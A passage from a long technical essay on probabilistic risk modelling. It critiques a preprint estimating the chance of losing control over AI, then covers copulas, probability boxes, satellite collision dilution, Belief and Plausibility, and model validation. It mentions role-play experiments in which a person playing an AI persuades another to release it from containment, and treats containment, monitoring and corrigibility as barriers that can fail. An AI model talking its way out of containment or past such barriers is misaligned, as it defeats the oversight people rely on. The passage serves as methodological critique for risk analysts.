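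Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Several barriers can therefore be worthwhile even when multiplying their failure probabilities exaggerates the benefit.

### Where the inputs came from

The authors took their inputs from books, reports and surveys, and explained each choice in a note. For 12 of the 23 inputs behind the 12.8%, they wrote that they had inferred the value and had no direct quotation for it. The range for containment, for example, comes from discussions of role-playing experiments in which one person, playing an AI, tries to talk another into releasing it. Because the person playing the AI succeeded on "many - but not all - occasions", the authors gave containment a failure probability of 50% to 70%.

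Every barrier has a range of exactly ten percentage points either side of its most likely value. This width looks like a convention, because sources that disagreed to different degrees would be unlikely to produce it 17 times. The preprint also cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI for a much wider range, a 10% to 80% chance of losing control over superintelligent systems. The input ranges are therefore already narrow before the assumption of independence narrows the result further.

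The authors also report that their result agrees with expert estimates. They compare it with the 10% risk from unaligned AI in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, the risk of more than 10% in Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and surveys of AI researchers. But the notes list Ord, Carlsmith, Gladstone AI and one of the surveys as sources for the model's inputs. If those sources' estimates are too high or too low, the model's result will tend to be wrong in the same direction and still agree with them.

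Several of the estimates also concern a different event. Ord and Carlsmith estimate the risk of existential catastrophe, whereas the 12.8% is the probability of losing control, which the model treats as an earlier step. The closest outcome in the model to existential catastrophe is human marginalization, disempowerment or extinction. Multiplying 12.8% by the failure probabilities of the three barriers against that outcome (70%, 65% and 50%) gives about 2.9%, well below the 10% that the authors say they agree with.

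### The severity score

On the other side of the bowtie, the paper lists six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to extinction, with severity ratings from 7 to 10. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale, describes this figure as conditional on losing control, and takes it as a sign that mitigation works in most scenarios.

Their formula instead multiplies the severity of each consequence by the failure probabilities of its barriers and by the probability of losing control. With the most likely inputs, it gives about 1.8, close to the published score. So the score is low mainly because the model gives humans an 87% chance of keeping control.

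A truly conditional score would leave that factor out, and the sum would then be about 14 on a ten-point scale. It can exceed 10 because several consequences can occur together and the formula adds their severities. If the consequences are independent, as the model assumes, at least one of the six gets past its barriers in about 85% of cases in which humans lose control, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that mitigation usually works.

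Like the main result, the severity score looks more certain than the inputs allow. Its interval runs from 1.75 to 1.96, about 6% either side, while the probability of losing control varies by about 12% either side. Multiplying that probability by further independent inputs cannot reduce the relative spread, so the simulation probably used a fixed probability at this step.

### Ways to include dependence

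The simplest remedy is to sample each shared variable once per trial. Drouin and colleagues recommend this for components whose failure rates come from the same data, so that every such component uses the same sampled rate in a given trial. An analyst can do the same for shared causes. In the loss-of-control model, the difficulty of alignment could be a separate input, sampled once per trial, and the failure probabilities of alignment techniques, corrigibility training and monitoring could all depend on it. Experts can argue about how hard alignment is more easily than they can supply a correlation between two barriers.

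Where no single cause stands out, analysts can draw correlated samples using a copula, a function that links the percentiles of several inputs without changing the distribution of any one of them. In the most common version, the computer draws a set of correlated normal numbers, converts each to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the input's triangular distribution. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) reviewed the method for Sandia National Laboratories in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, along with what they considered dangerous myths among risk analysts about dependence.

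Correlated sampling requires someone to supply the correlations, and a single correlation may miss what happens in extreme cases. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) proves that losses can behave independently up to a threshold and move together perfectly beyond it, while a standard measure of their dependence stays arbitrarily close to zero. According to *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026), requiring the model to stay close to a trusted reference may not help either, because the worst case in the tail can be as bad as if nothing were known about dependence. Barriers that seem unrelated in ordinary tests could therefore fail together against an unusually capable AI.

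The most cautious remedy is to calculate bounds that assume nothing about dependence. If two barriers fail with probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability that both fail must satisfy:

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

For three barriers, the upper bound is the smallest of the three failure probabilities. With the most likely values in the loss-of-control model, the bounds on the probability of losing control are 0% and about 38%. With every input at its high end, the upper bound is 67%. These wide ranges show how much the 12.8% figure depends on multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities, though few decision-makers would find them helpful.

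Bounds can also be wider than necessary if the analyst forgets that a variable is repeated. Suppose *a* lies between 1 and 2, *b* between −1 and 1, and *c* between 3 and 4. Gray and colleagues show that calculating *ab* + *ac* term by term gives a range of 1 to 10, whereas *a*(*b* + *c*) gives 2 to 10. The minimum of 1 comes from using *a* = 2 in *ab* but *a* = 1 in *ac*. In random sampling, by contrast, treating a repeated barrier as several unrelated ones made the interval too narrow.

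In *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, Iskandar (2026) combines copulas with bounds and argues that independence should be a substantive assumption, not a default. In an example about testing imported animals for disease, the probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million was between 0% and 47.7% when the inputs were independent. Leaving the dependence between two pairs of inputs unspecified raised the upper bound to 52.5%. The change is modest because the model has only four uncertain inputs and two of them have very wide ranges. The loss-of-control model has 23 inputs with fairly narrow ranges, so assuming independence could narrow its interval much more.

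The full method requires a lot of computation for models of that size. Iskandar calculates that 20 uncertain inputs, each divided into five slices, produce about 95 trillion combinations to evaluate. Rerunning a simulation with the repeated barriers drawn once, and then with correlations of 0.1 and 0.5, takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet.

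## When ignorance is entered as a probability distribution

The loss-of-control model uses a triangular distribution for the probability that containment fails, ranging from 50% to 70% with 60% most likely. An analyst would enter the same distribution whether containment fails more often in some laboratories than in others, or has the same failure probability everywhere but nobody knows what it is.

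The difference between ignorance and variation matters once the model covers more than one laboratory. Suppose 100 laboratories rely on containment. If the failure probability varies from one laboratory to the next, high and low values mostly cancel, and the average across laboratories has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. If all 100 share one unknown probability, the standard deviation is 4.1 points. A simulation that still draws a new value for each laboratory in this second case treats ignorance as variation and understates the standard deviation by a factor of about ten.

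Drawing one value per trial corrects that error, as it does with the repeated barriers. But the analyst still has to enter how likely each value between 50% and 70% is, and someone who knows only the two bounds has no basis for doing so.

### Multiplying two ranges

Scott Ferson put a small version of this problem to an email list for risk analysts. One quantity, *A*, lies between 0.2 and 0.4, another, *B*, lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and the analyst knows nothing else about them. What is their product? Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, reports that about two thirds of the 55 people who replied used interval arithmetic, which here multiplies the two lowest values and the two highest:

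*AB* = [0.2 × 0.3, 0.4 × 0.5] = [0.06, 0.20]

Almost a third preferred a probabilistic method. Most of them described a Monte Carlo simulation with uniform distributions, which make every value in a range equally likely.

The simulated product has the same end points, but its values cluster near the middle. Its curve is highest between 0.10 and 0.12, 90% of the trials fall between 0.076 and 0.172, and only 2.6% exceed 0.18. The peak again comes from independent errors cancelling, and nothing in the problem supports it. *A* might be exactly 0.4 and *B* exactly 0.5, in which case the product is always 0.20.

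The idea of giving unknown values equal probability, called the "principle of insufficient reason", goes back to Laplace. One difficulty is that the answer depends on how the analyst expresses the quantity. If a failure rate is between 0.2 and 0.4 per year, the average time between failures is between 2.5 and 5 years. A uniform distribution for the rate gives a 50% chance that the rate is below 0.3, while a uniform distribution for the time gives a 67% chance.

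### Ferson's four limits

Ferson draws four limits of Monte Carlo methods from this and nine similar problems:

1. They need a great deal of information, and where data are missing, the analyst has to fill the gap with assumptions.
2. They cannot carry partial ignorance through a calculation, at least if probability means frequency. The product of *A* and *B* is an example.
3. They cannot show that the risk of exceeding some level is no larger than a given figure. In one of the problems, a simulation with independent inputs gives a 6.5% chance that a product exceeds 14. Without an assumption about dependence, the chance could be anything from zero to 25%.
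4. They cannot work backwards from a result to an input. Suppose *A* × *B* = *C*, and an analyst who knows the distributions of *A* and *C* wants that of *B*, as when planners work out how clean a polluted site must be. Dividing random draws of *C* by independent draws of *A* gives the wrong answer, because *C* depends on *A*. In Ferson's example, *A* varies by about 10% and *C* by about 20%. The correct *B* varies by about 17%, but the simulated one varies by about 22%, and multiplying it by *A* again gives a *C* that varies by 24%.

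### Worse tracking data, lower computed risk

In some models, entering ignorance as a distribution makes a danger look smaller the less the analyst knows. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, which appeared in a journal in 2019, studied how satellite operators decide whether to move out of the way of another object. The operators estimate the distance *D* at which the two objects will pass. They treat the tracking error as a normal distribution with standard deviation *S* in each direction, and calculate how much of it falls within the objects' combined radius *R*. When *S* is much larger than *R*:

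P(collision) ≈ (*R*²/2*S*²) × e^(−*D*²/2*S*²)

Take two satellites with a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated miss distance of 200 metres.

| Tracking error *S* (metres) | Computed collisions per million |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7 |
| 141 | 920 |
| 500 | 185 |
| 1,000 | 49 |
| 2,000 | 12 |

With an error of 50 metres, the estimated separation of 200 metres is good evidence of a miss. As the error grows, a collision becomes more consistent with the data and its probability rises. Beyond 141 metres, the probability falls because the distribution spreads over a larger area and less of it lies on the small circle where the satellites would collide. Engineers call this fall probability dilution.

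*Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) reports that NASA's collision-avoidance programme treats a collision probability above 100 in a million as grounds for action. With a tracking error of 1,000 metres, even data that pointed to a direct hit would give a probability of only 50 in a million, so no measurement could reach the threshold for action.

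The same arithmetic would be correct if the distribution described real variation. Balch and colleagues point out that if two satellites were on course to collide and one had a faulty thruster firing in random directions, stronger random pushes would make a miss more likely. Poorer tracking does not have this effect, because it does not change either satellite's path.

Their false confidence theorem generalizes the problem. It applies to any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution for a fixed unknown quantity. There is always some false statement to which such a method will assign a probability of at least 99% in at least 95% of the data sets it could receive. The same is true for any other probability and frequency below 100%.

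The proof starts with a region around the true value that is small enough for the distribution to put less than 1% of its probability there. The statement that the value lies outside this region is false, but it receives more than 99% of the probability because probabilities must add up to 1. In the satellite example, the region is the set of positions in which the satellites collide, and the false statement is that they will miss.

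The theorem shows only that such statements exist, and many are of no practical interest. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found more extreme effects when the quantity of interest was a product or ratio of several unknowns. In one simulation, the true product was 10 and each factor had a single observation. In almost every data set, the distribution gave less than 50% probability to an interval more than 12 wide around 10. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, similarly trace the satellite problem to combining vague starting assumptions about position with a nonlinear function of it, distance. They propose a differently constructed distribution, which gives more than 95% confidence in a miss for only 5% of data sets when two satellites only just collide.

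The theorem concerns distributions computed from data, so it does not strictly apply to a triangular distribution drawn by an expert. Dilution can still occur in a judgment-based model if the danger lies within a limited range. Suppose a machine shakes itself apart if its natural frequency is between 4 and 5 hertz. An engineer who enters a uniform distribution from 0 to 10 hertz gets a risk of 10%, and one who knows less and enters 0 to 100 hertz gets 1%. But when the danger lies beyond a limit, as in a cost overrun, widening the range usually raises the computed risk.

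### Probability boxes

A probability box is a pair of curves that enclose every distribution consistent with what the analyst knows. In another of Ferson's problems, *A* is known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.3. *B* actually varies, with a lognormal distribution that has a median of 5 and a standard deviation of 20% of its mean. The problem is to find how often the product of *A* and *B* is below 1.

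If *A* is 0.2, the product is below 1 whenever *B* is below 5, which happens 50% of the time. If *A* is 0.3, *B* has to be below 3.33, which happens 2% of the time. The probability that the product is below 1 therefore lies between 2% and 50%. Repeating the calculation for other values of the product gives the two curves.

| Product below | Simulation with uniform *A* | Probability box |
|---|---|---|
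| 1.00 | 17% | 2% to 50% |
| 1.25 | 51% | 18% to 87% |
| 1.50 | 79% | 50% to 98% |

The box separates the two kinds of uncertainty, as a two-dimensional simulation does. The slope of each curve comes from the variation in *B*, and the gap between the curves comes from ignorance about *A*.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends another alternative for AI risk, based on a mathematical theory of evidence. Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown. Belief in a star counts only the evidence for it, and Plausibility is whatever the evidence against it leaves open:

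Belief = 1/6 ≈ 17%

Plausibility = 1 − 2/6 = 4/6 ≈ 67%

If you can see three faces of a six-sided die and one has a star, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the proportion among the visible faces. If you thought each hidden face was equally likely to be starred or blank, you would answer 5/12. The true chance is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on how many hidden faces have stars, and rolling the die many times would reveal which. The gap between Belief (1/6, the lowest possible chance) and Plausibility (4/6, the highest) measures how much of the answer depends on the hidden faces.

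Lohn suggests asking experts on AI catastrophe for three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is then the first number divided by the sum of the first two. This can change what a disagreement appears to be about. In one study, a group concerned about AI put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Nobody asked either group for the three numbers, but answers of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would produce those probabilities. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it.

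Combining experts' judgments requires further choices. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or certainty that there will be no catastrophe. If they represent certainty, the conflict between the experts is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Dempster's rule removes this conflict and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

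| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |

So the same two statements can yield a Belief of 3% or 32%, depending on the rule. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can lead to strange results and that no rule is always the right one.

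### The case for probability

Ferson's argument assumes that probability measures how often something happens, and he admits that most theorists have abandoned this view. Bayesian statisticians treat probability as a degree of belief, so they accept giving a distribution to a fixed but unknown quantity. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004), in *Probability is perfect, but we can't elicit it perfectly*, argue that probability is in principle the right way to represent every form of uncertainty. They see elicitation as the weak point, because people find it hard to express what they know as probabilities. They would keep probability and explicitly model the imprecision in the elicited distribution.

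On this view, the peak in the product of *A* and *B* comes from what the analyst entered. Someone who considers every value equally likely, and thinks that knowing *A* wouldn't help predict *B*, should expect a product near the middle. An analyst who doesn't hold these beliefs has entered the wrong distributions. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) accept that this is a common problem, because analysts usually fit a convenient shape, such as the triangle, to a few elicited values.

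Cooke defends probability because choices give it a clear meaning. In *The anatomy of the squizzel* (Cooke, 2004), John chooses between two lottery tickets. One pays $10,000 if France wins the next football World Cup, and the other pays the same if the United States wins. If he takes the French ticket, he considers a French win at least as likely. If all his choices meet certain consistency conditions, exactly one set of probabilities fits them. Cooke found no comparable foundation in general use for fuzzy sets or possibility theory, two alternatives to probability.

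This objection is weak against probability boxes, because their bounds are ordinary probabilities. It is more serious for Belief and Plausibility. A gambler who hears that a star has a Belief of 1/6 and a Plausibility of 4/6 still doesn't know what odds to accept.

The satellite dispute depends partly on which error rate matters. With a tracking error of 1,000 metres and an alarm level of 100 in a million, operators would miss every collision. But if the positions assumed before tracking match those of real encounters, at most about 50 in a million dismissed encounters would end in a collision. Both can be true because collisions are so rare. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) accepts that false confidence disappears if the prior probabilities (those assigned before seeing the data) are real.

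Balch and colleagues therefore show that a low computed probability is not enough to certify a particular encounter as safe. The Bayesian argument shows that the same probability can still be a sound guide across many encounters, as long as the prior is realistic. Operators can check their prior against records of past encounters, but forecasters of a loss of control over AI have no such records.

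### Bounds that are too wide to act on

Suppose a precaution costs 5 million and would prevent a loss of 100 million. On average, it is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 5%. A probability box of 2% to 50% includes values on both sides of that threshold, so it does not determine whether to buy. The manager can collect more data or plan for the worst case, but planning for the worst case is a policy choice that does not follow from the mathematics.

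Balch and colleagues propose that satellite operators act whenever the regions of uncertainty around two objects overlap. Hejduk and Snow applied a version of this rule to NASA's records from October 2018 to December 2023. For satellites at 600 to 800 kilometres, it would have required action about 75 to 90 times per spacecraft per year, compared with one or two times under the probability threshold. At 350 to 500 kilometres, it would have required action about 230 to 250 times, compared with seven or eight. Hejduk and Snow consider this more than operators could handle.

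Less drastic changes look more practical. One is to replace a diluted probability with the highest value that any tracking error could produce, which in the earlier table means using 920 in a million instead of 49. In the same records, this would have added about one alarm per spacecraft per year in the higher band and three or four in the lower one. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates how surprising the tracking data would be if a collision were coming. In a test on 19,317 real encounters, each altered to produce one hit and one miss, this measure separated hits from misses better than the collision probability did.

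The alternatives also depend on judgments that can be wrong. If the true value of *A* is 0.15, outside the probability box's range of 0.2 to 0.3, the product is below 1 about 93% of the time, far above the stated 2% to 50%. The overlap rule assumes that tracking errors are unbiased and roughly normal. Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to elicit accurately as probabilities, and might be less accurate because analysts have had less practice with them.

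Cooke, whose university group had by then taken part in more than 10,000 elicitations, calls it "foolhardy" to use subjective assessments without checking how well the experts perform. Analysts can check bounds the same way as probabilities, by asking experts for ranges on quantities whose true values are available and counting how many of those values fall outside the ranges.

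## What it takes to show that a risk model is valid

A judgment-based risk model is valid if it is fit for a stated use. In the three-item project, suppose again that the expert put the worst case for each item at 150 million when it should have been 200 million. The expert's model is still good enough for a manager who wants to know whether 300 million is likely to be enough. It gives a 12% chance and the corrected model gives about 3%, so the answer is no either way. But it would badly mislead a manager who wants a budget with a 90% chance of being enough, because it gives 364 million, which has only a 38% chance of being enough in the corrected model.

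In *Safeguarding the usability and credibility of flood hazard and risk assessments*, Merz, Blöschl and colleagues (2024) also judge models by how well they suit an intended use, partly because flood risk is a probability distribution of damage, which nobody can observe directly.

How accurate a risk model has to be depends on what it is used for. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, give the example of an aircraft system that may have at most one dangerous fault per million flight hours. If analysts estimate 0.8 faults per million hours, an underestimate of more than 0.2 could lead them to accept an unsafe system. If they estimate 0.01, they could be wrong by a factor of nearly 100 and still make the right decision.

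Validity also depends on who uses the model. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, points out that accurate equations may be too complex for the people who need an explanation from them. She also distinguishes a model that succeeds once, which can be luck, from one that is very likely to succeed whenever a certain kind of user applies it in a certain way. An analyst who recommends a model for future projects is claiming that it is the second kind.

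### Properties that fall short of validity

Verification checks only that the computer calculates what the analyst specified. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (Sornette, Davis and colleagues, 2007) quotes the engineer Patrick Roache, who described verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations".

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. An expert who thinks that the main parachute fails once in 1,000 jumps and that both parachutes fail once in 500 is incoherent, because both parachutes cannot fail more often than the main one does. But coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. If the true rate is one failure in 1,000 jumps, an expert who gives the main parachute a 10% chance of failing and a 90% chance of opening is coherent but overestimates the chance of failure by a factor of 100.

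Reliability is the consistency of the "measuring instrument". In *Quantitative Risk Assessment*, Aven (2011) counts the analysts and experts as part of that instrument, along with their methods. Rae and colleagues treat reliability as a precondition of accuracy. They reviewed exercises in which several teams used the same source data to estimate the likelihood of civilian deaths from a gas release. The teams could choose their own methods, and their answers commonly differed by a factor of more than 1,000 and sometimes by as much as a million. Most of those answers must have been far from the truth. Agreement would not have shown that the answers were accurate, because every team could have made the same mistake.

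Rae and colleagues conclude that quantitative risk assessment in general is not accurate enough for comparing a total risk with a target. They still believe it probably helps engineers design safer systems, although they found no controlled evidence that it does so better than cheaper methods.

Face validity, or plausibility to experts, is weaker still. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013) note in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* that psychologists who design tests rank it as the weakest form of validity.

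Some risk analysts accept a weaker definition of validity. Under one criterion that Rae and colleagues take from Aven and Heide, a risk assessment can be valid if its probabilities adequately describe the assessors' uncertainty. A model that meets this criterion is adequate for reporting what the assessors believe, but a manager setting a budget also needs those beliefs to be reasonably accurate.

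### Why nobody can prove a model true

In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that it is impossible to verify or validate a model of a natural system, if those words mean showing that the model is true. At the time, US agencies were using groundwater models to judge whether a nuclear waste site would be safe.

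Their argument starts from the fact that natural systems are open, which means a model never includes everything that could affect the outcome. Suppose someone says they will stay home and work on a paper if it rains. It rains, but a friend finds the house empty because there has been a death in the family. The statement was incomplete, and the friend could not have known that in advance. If the friend had found the person at home working, it would not follow that it was raining. Concluding that a model is true because its prediction came true is the same mistake, known as affirming the consequent.

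Different models can also produce the same result. If the three-item project ends up costing 380 million, that matches the mean of a model with worst cases of 200 million, but also the mean of a model with worst cases of 150 million and a fourth item costing 50 million. Errors can also cancel, so a model that contains them may still give the right total.

Testing a model against fresh data is weaker evidence of validity than it seems. Some hydrologists tune a model to one half of their data and test it on the other half. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually fails the test, and the modelers then use the second half to tune it further. Even a model that matches past data well may predict the future poorly. They cite a review of five studies that checked models' predictions years later and found that none had been accurate. Five cases are too few to estimate a failure rate,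 but the typical causes, a misunderstanding of the system or an unforeseen change in conditions, could affect any forecast.

Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can partly confirm a model, and that more numerous and varied observations confirm it more strongly. They think models are mainly useful for guiding further research.

### Testing adequacy instead of truth

One reply is that the same argument applies to all of science. Sornette, Davis and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Model Validation*, observe that a statistical test never proves a hypothesis. It can only fail to reject it, and people come to trust a hypothesis that survives many tests. They propose updating trust in a model after each test:

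trust after the test = trust before the test × *F*

The multiplier *F* is above 1 if the model does well on a test and below 1 if it does badly. It depends on how well the model fits the new observations compared with all conceivable alternatives, and on how likely the test was to expose a new kind of flaw. Repeating an old experiment normally counts only as enlarging it. Someone has to judge how novel each test is, which Sornette and colleagues acknowledge is the weak point.

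Parker would test the narrower hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. She sees little sense in trying to confirm the whole model, because modelers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false. Trying to do so can even cause overconfidence, because users may take one successful prediction as a reason to trust everything else the model produces. Climate scientists have in effect tested models for particular purposes. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they excluded some models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming but not when estimating certain other variables.

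Parker's approach answers the logical objection but not the practical one. Evaluators can test a forecast of tomorrow's wind power by waiting a day, and test the method by repeating this many times, but they can't wait for a reactor breach to find out whether a model of the fallout is adequate. The approach also requires the purpose to stay fixed. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that the approach can fail for data models when different people generate and use the data. A similar problem arises if researchers calculate a risk figure to compare safeguards and a legislator then treats it as a forecast.

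### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

When outcomes are available, analysts can score the probabilities. A single outcome is little evidence of whether a forecast of 80% was accurate, so they look at many forecasts together. If the forecasts are well calibrated, events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Analysts also measure resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate cases where the event is common from cases where it is rare.

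The Brier score measures both. For each forecast, the analyst takes the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averages the squared differences:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. Suppose that 10 of 20 projects run over budget. Ana gives every project a 50% chance of running over. Ben gives ten projects an 80% chance, and eight of them run over. He gives the other ten a 20% chance, and two of them run over. Carla picks out the same two groups but gives them chances of 95% and 5%.

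| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Carla | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual rate in each group. For Carla, that is (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.0225 in both groups. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's rate and the overall rate, (0.80 − 0.50)² = 0.09. The three parts fit together as follows, where *r* is the overall rate:

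Brier score = *r*(1 − *r*) + calibration error − resolution

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which projects to watch. Carla's do, but anyone who relied on them to budget for overruns would set aside too much money where she forecasts 95% and too little where she forecasts 5%.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. But it is a poor guide to rare events. If the true risk is one in 1,000 a year, forecasting zero every year scores worse than forecasting the true risk by an average of only one millionth per forecast. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty, but only once the event has occurred.

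### How much evidence a test needs

Suppose an event has the same probability *p* every year, independently of other years. The chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate when *n* is large. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have had more than 30 cases without a disastrous complication. After 100 operations without a death, for example, the risk of death could still be as high as 3%.

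By the same rule, supporting a claim that the annual risk is at most one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 years without an event. Even a correct model would usually fail this test, because if the risk is exactly one in 1,000, there is a 95% chance of at least one event in that time. With one event on record, the upper bound is about 4.7/*n*, so the test takes about 4,700 years.

Rae and colleagues consider a plant with an estimated rate of one accident per million years and a lifetime of 40 years. They call a lifetime without accidents "negligible evidence" for the estimate. The chance of 40 years without an accident is 99.996% if the estimate is right, and still 96% if the true rate is a thousand times higher. A single accident would be far more informative, because its chance would be only 0.004% if the estimate were right.

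Analysts can shorten the wait by pooling records. Three hundred plants running for ten years provide 3,000 plant-years of evidence, but only if the plants have similar risks and would fail independently. If they all contain the same faulty valve, which fails in its fifteenth year, the pooled record will show no valve failures and will understate the risk.

Experts' ranges for ordinary quantities are easier to test than their estimates of rare events, because many of the true values become known within months. Suppose an expert gives 90% intervals for ten such quantities, and the errors are independent. If the intervals are calibrated, six or fewer will contain the true value only about 1.3% of the time, so a result that poor is good evidence of overconfidence. A better result is much weaker evidence of calibration, because an expert whose intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time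 would still have a 38% chance of getting seven or more right.

| Intervals tested | Expert fails with this many hits or fewer | Chance of failing if true coverage is 90% | If 80% | If 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1.3% | 12% | 62% |
| 20 | 14 | 1.1% | 20% | 87% |
| 30 | 22 | 0.8% | 24% | 96% |

A test of thirty questions will identify a badly overconfident expert, but three out of four experts whose 90% intervals contain the true value only 80% of the time would still pass. The questions also have to be independent, because ten price forecasts that all depend on next year's inflation provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Testing a panel also requires deciding how to combine its members' answers.

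### Testing a model when the final event is out of reach

Analysts can often test the parts of a model separately. In the NRC's parachute example, directly supporting a risk of one casualty in 100,000 jumps would take 300,000 jumps without a casualty. Supporting the two failure rates separately would take about 3,000 openings of the main parachute and 300 of the reserve, all without a failure. This reduction in testing depends on the structure of the tree. Technicians would have to test the reserve in the conditions that follow a failure of the main parachute, such as a spin. Testing either parachute would not reveal a branch missing from the tree.

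In some fields, engineers decide in advance how accurate each component of a model must be. Parker gives the example of a requirement that one component's results stay within 5% of observed values. She adds that a model can still be adequate despite a large error in one component if another part reliably compensates for it.

Precursors are events that occur earlier in the chain and more often. On the NRC's figures, 20,000 jumps would include about 20 failures of the main parachute and probably no casualties, so counting those failures can test the first branch long before anyone can test the final figure. But common events may not resemble rare ones. Merz and colleagues explain that extreme floods often arise from different mechanisms than smaller ones, so a model that fits frequent floods well may fail on an extreme one.

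A backtest runs the model on past cases and compares the results with what happened. In a German backtest that Merz and colleagues describe, the damage reported for four of five large floods fell within the model's uncertainty range. It badly underestimated the damage from the fifth, in 2002, when more than 100 dikes broke. The model did not include dike breaches, so the backtest exposed a structural error that better damage estimates would not have fixed.

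Results can also depend on which model and record the analysts compare. One study of the UK put modeled flood risk at between 2.1 and 9.1 times the compensation that insurers had paid over 20 years. Another study, of a different model, found that expected annual damage differed from the insurers' figure by only 2%. A close match is weaker evidence of validity if the modelers adjusted the model to produce it. Merz and colleagues report that some modelers change the assumed vulnerability of buildings until the total damage agrees with the records, which can hide a fault elsewhere in the model.

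An analyst can avoid this problem by registering a forecast before the outcome is known, publishing the model version, the exact event, its probability, the closing date and the result that would count as failure. Merz and colleagues note that this protects against hindsight bias but requires a relevant event to occur in time. As a substitute, they suggest withholding some past observations from the modeler. Withholding works less well with experts, because they will remember famous floods when they estimate how often dikes break.

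Sometimes the only option is to test the model on a different case. Scientists with a model of how radioactive material would spread from a reactor can check it against the spread of other substances elsewhere. Parker points out that success over simple terrain only weakly supports the model if the land around the reactor is more complex. Many analysts do not run even this kind of test. In *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, Sadeghi found that validation was not common practice among researchers and that practitioners lacked clear guidance on it.

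### Circular validation

Validation is circular when the evidence used to check a model also went into it. Pitchforth and Mengersen call this problem "criterion contamination". They ran into it while working with customs and border staff to build a Bayesian network of how long arriving passengers take to get through Australian airports. A common way to validate such a network is to ask the experts who built it whether it looks right, but Pitchforth and Mengersen remark that experts very rarely disagree with their own judgment.

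Asking the same experts again can still catch mistakes, such as an arrow that the analyst drew the wrong way round or a 15% that should have been 51%. This verifies that the model represents what the experts meant. But an expert who wrongly believes that an item cannot cost more than 150 million will also think that a P90 of 364 million looks reasonable.

Pitchforth and Mengersen recommend splitting the experts into one group that builds the model and another that judges it. They also suggest examining the structure, the categories and the probabilities separately, because reviewers can miss a weak part when they judge the model as a whole. Using a second group helps, but its members may have read the same papers and trained in the same places as the first group.

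Validation against published estimates can also be circular. The loss-of-control preprint, for example, compared its result with estimates that it had also used as sources for its inputs. When judging such a check, it helps to ask whether its result would have been different if the original experts had been wrong. A count of actual dike breaches would have given a different result, but a second opinion from the people who left the breaches out probably would not have.

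### What sensitivity analysis can add

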